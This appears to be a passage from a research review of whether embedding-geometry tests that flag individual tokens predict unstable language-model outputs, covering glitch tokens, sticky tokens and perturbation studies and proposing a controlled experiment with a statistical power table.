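Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave nine models reworded versions of the same instructions. Each of the ten tasks had five sets of prompts, with 15 paraphrases per set. They ran the models at a low and a high sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. They then converted the responses into vectors with sentence-embedding models and measured the cosine distance between responses to different paraphrases. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The mean distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B.

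Mistral-7B had a drift score of 0.43 and GPT-2 Large 0.64, although the manifold test flags nearly the same share of tokens in Mistral-7B (0.12 per cent) and GPT-2 (0.14 per cent). The models don't match exactly, since Li and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned Mistral. They link low drift to instruction tuning and larger size, which seems a much better explanation than anything in the embedding table. Their paraphrases also change many tokens at once, so drift can't be attributed to any single token. At the higher temperature, some of the distance would appear even between two answers to the same prompt.

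Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, avoided random sampling by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. They corrupted 1,000 sentences by dropping words or replacing characters, ran the clean and corrupted versions through 18 language models, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$:

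$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37.

When words were dropped, the models' outputs deteriorated at almost the same rate as one another. Their curves differed by 2.0 per cent on average, compared with 4.8 per cent when characters were altered. Tao and colleagues attribute this difference to tokenization. Dropping a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, while a single wrong character can make the tokenizer split the word into several unrelated fragments. At the same corruption rate, altered characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropped words did.

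Robinson and colleagues expect models to differ considerably in how they respond to prompts with flagged tokens, because each model has its own irregularities. The similar curves under word dropout don't contradict this, since an average over 1,000 ordinary sentences would hide an effect limited to one token in 840. But the tokenization result offers a simpler explanation for some prompt sensitivity. A change that looks tiny to the user can replace several tokens, giving the model a very different input even if the token subspace is smooth. Replacing even one token isn't a small change in GPT-2, because its tokens are far from their nearest neighbours.

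### Replacing a single token

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) came closer to the experiment needed to test the claim in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. They replaced one token at a time in film reviews with the token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction, using a version of BERT, an older model that reads text without generating it. Replacing rare tokens shifted the review's embedding more than replacing common ones. The tokens with the smallest shifts were mostly punctuation marks and numbers.

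This result concerns the embedding table more than how the model processes the change. The two versions differ in only one token, and the shift is measured before the layers combine any tokens, so it is essentially the distance between the old token and its replacement. Rare tokens in BERT therefore tend to have more distant neighbours. If the same holds for GPT-2, frequency could affect both a token's volume–radius curve and how well the model has learned to use it. Flagged tokens might then produce less stable outputs than randomly chosen ones even without a singularity.

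Conti and colleagues also followed the least disruptive replacements through BERT's 12 layers. The average distance between the original and altered versions grew with depth, except at the last layer, where fine-tuning had adapted the model to classify reviews. Some of this growth may only reflect longer vectors, and the researchers did not compare it with local dimension or look for singular tokens.

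A ratio of output distance to input distance is a more direct measure of amplification. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, calculate such a ratio $\gamma$ for pairs of neighbouring prompts and score each prompt by averaging

$$\gamma^3+\gamma^{-3}$$

over its neighbours. They report that attacks on a model become more efficient when they target the prompts with high scores first, so the score does seem to identify fragile inputs.

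The score can't directly test the claim about flagged tokens, because Cheng and colleagues combine all the tokens of a prompt into one vector before measuring distances. It also penalizes doubling and halving a distance equally, since $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=1/2$ both give 8.125, but only values of $\gamma$ above 1 correspond to the instability that Robinson and colleagues predict. One could calculate $\gamma$ for prompts that differ in a single word and check whether it is larger when that word is a flagged token.

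### Glitch tokens

Robinson and colleagues suggest on their poster that irregularities may explain glitch tokens, which make a model behave strangely when they appear in a prompt. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-3 used the same vocabulary, and in early 2023 users found that some GPT-3 models could not repeat the name when asked.

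The usual explanation is that such tokens appeared too rarely in the model's training data. Developers can build a vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a username that was common in the first may hardly occur in the second. Its embedding then stays close to its random starting value, and the later layers never learn to process it.

Sander Land and Max Bartolo developed a systematic search for these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which *How Many Glitch Tokens Hide in Popular LLMs?* reprints. They first analyse the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because some vocabulary entries can never occur in ordinary input. They then use the model's weights to pick out tokens that look under-trained. In models with separate input and output tables, one sign is an unusually short input vector, because weight decay shrinks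 rows that training seldom updates. Finally, they test the model's behaviour, which the 2025 tests never do, by prompting it to repeat each candidate and checking whether it can.

The 68 flagged entries do not include the best-known glitch tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "petertodd" and "gmaxwell". The list includes ordinary words such as "Disney", "playground" and "efficient". A few of its fragments may be under-trained. For example, "rodu" was probably created as a step toward longer tokens such as "product", which now replace it in most texts.

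This is evidence against the proposed explanation but does not refute it, because a token that passes the tests may still be singular. If singularities caused most glitches and the tests could detect them, well-known glitch tokens should be flagged far more often than other tokens. No published result links glitch tokens to flagged tokens.

Under-trained tokens could also affect the tests without being flagged. Quemy found that unusually short embeddings are the nearest neighbours of most other tokens in the Pythia models. If many of these short embeddings belong to under-trained tokens, they could cause rejections at ordinary words that the model handles well.

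Fan, Li and Li later proposed GlitchCleaner, which aims to repair glitches by adding small auxiliary branches to components in selected layers of a model. This bears on the claim in Robinson and colleagues' poster that fine-tuning does not resolve the instabilities. If such a repair works while the embedding table stays unchanged, later layers can correct a glitch regardless of the geometry around the token.

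### Sticky tokens

Some tokens also have disproportionate effects in text-embedding models, which convert whole sentences into vectors for search and comparison. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 868 "sticky tokens" across 40 such models. Repeatedly inserting a sticky token into a sentence pulls that sentence's similarity to other sentences towards a fixed value, whatever the sentences mean. In one version of Sentence-T5, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls the similarity towards about 0.8. Inserting sticky tokens cut some models' retrieval accuracy by more than half on one search benchmark.

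Many sticky tokens are special symbols, unused entries or word fragments, but the lists also include "velvet", "carpet" and "human". Chen and colleagues found sticky tokens by inserting tokens and measuring the effect, and did not test local geometry. A sticky token makes the result depend less on the rest of the sentence, which is almost the opposite of the predicted instability. Sticky tokens show that one token can dominate a model's output, at least when repeated, but they aren't evidence that the manifold test would find such a token.

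### The missing experiment

A direct test should start from the lists of flagged tokens, because a random sample of 1,000 GPT-2 tokens would include only one or two. Each flagged token should be compared with perhaps ten unflagged tokens of the same part of speech, with similar training frequency, vector length and distance to the nearest neighbours. Pythia is the most convenient model for matching on frequency because its training data are public. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so its token frequencies would have to be estimated from a public imitation of that text.

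To test the claim, an experimenter has to make the same small change to both equivalent prompts and calculate how far each next-token distribution moves. The divergence between the two prompts' distributions is a single number for the pair, so it doesn't show which prompt is less stable. Suppose one prompt is "The minister called the plan laughable because" and the other has "ridiculous" instead. The experimenter could replace "plan" with "proposal" in both. If the claim is true, the distribution should move further for the prompt with "laughable", which is flagged in GPT-2. Control pairs, in which neither word is flagged, would show how much two synonyms normally differ.

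The geometric argument concerns the position of the flagged token, so a second measurement should replace that token and keep the rest of the prompt the same. "Laughable" would be replaced with a word of similar meaning, and each control word with a synonym about equally far away in the embedding table. Dividing the divergence by that distance gives a rough measure of how sharply the model's output changes near the token. This test doesn't work for names such as "Disney" or most word fragments, because they have no synonyms. Changing another word in the prompt works for any token that occurs in normal text.

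Twenty sentences per token would be a reasonable start. With 66 distinct flagged tokens in GPT-2 and 660 controls, that makes 14,520 sentences, each in three versions, which a single graphics card could process quickly. The experimenter should average the divergence over several positions in a fixed continuation, because the next token is often easy to predict whatever came before.

The number of flagged tokens limits the experiment more than computing time does. Extra sentences make the measurement for each token more precise, but they don't add tokens. The table gives rough calculations of the smallest average difference between flagged tokens and controls that the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting at the 5 per cent level. The unit is the standard deviation of the divergence between tokens, and each flagged token has ten controls:

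| Flagged tokens included | Number | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, manifold test | 66 | 0.36 |
| All four models, manifold test | 193 | 0.21 |
| All four models, fiber bundle test | 23 | 0.61 |
| Left after correction at 0.05, if the printed p-values are uncorrected | 7 | 1.1 |

False rejections would make an effect harder to find. If the printed p-values are uncorrected and otherwise accurate, about 50 of GPT-2's 68 rejections would be expected by chance. Even if the remaining tokens were less stable by one standard deviation, the average difference for the whole list would be only about 0.26 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably with 66 tokens. Pooling the four models doesn't help, because the expected difference falls to about 0.16.

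Using the p-values of all tokens would therefore be better than using a yes-or-no list. Running the released code would provide them, and the experimenter could then check whether divergence rises as the p-value falls. A sample of 5,000 tokens would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.04, but few of those tokens would have extreme p-values, so the sample should also include every flagged token.

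Llemma and Mistral allow an even better comparison, because they share most of their vocabulary but their printed lists of flagged tokens don't overlap. "Ember" is flagged in Mistral but not in Llemma, and the reverse is true of "victory". Testing both words in both models holds spelling and meaning constant, and comparing the two groups of words cancels out any general difference in stability between the models. Training frequency would still need checking, since Llemma's developers trained it further on mathematical text.

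### Results that would support or refute the claim

The strongest evidence would be that outputs diverge more for flagged tokens than for matched controls in several models, with the largest differences at the smallest p-values. A word should also produce less stable outputs in a model where it is flagged than in one where it isn't. These results would show that the tests predict instability, but not that singularities cause it. A sudden change in token density can also lead to a rejection, and it might occur where the model's function is steep.

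If flagged tokens were less stable than random tokens but no different from matched controls, frequency or vector length would probably explain the instability. The lists of flagged tokens might still be useful as a warning, but counting how often each token occurs in the training text would be simpler.

The published claim is about the tokens the tests flag, so a difference close to zero would refute it if the confidence interval excluded anything above about 0.2 standard deviations. This result would not show that singularities are harmless, because the flagged tokens might be mostly false rejections, and any real singularities might be at tokens that passed the tests.
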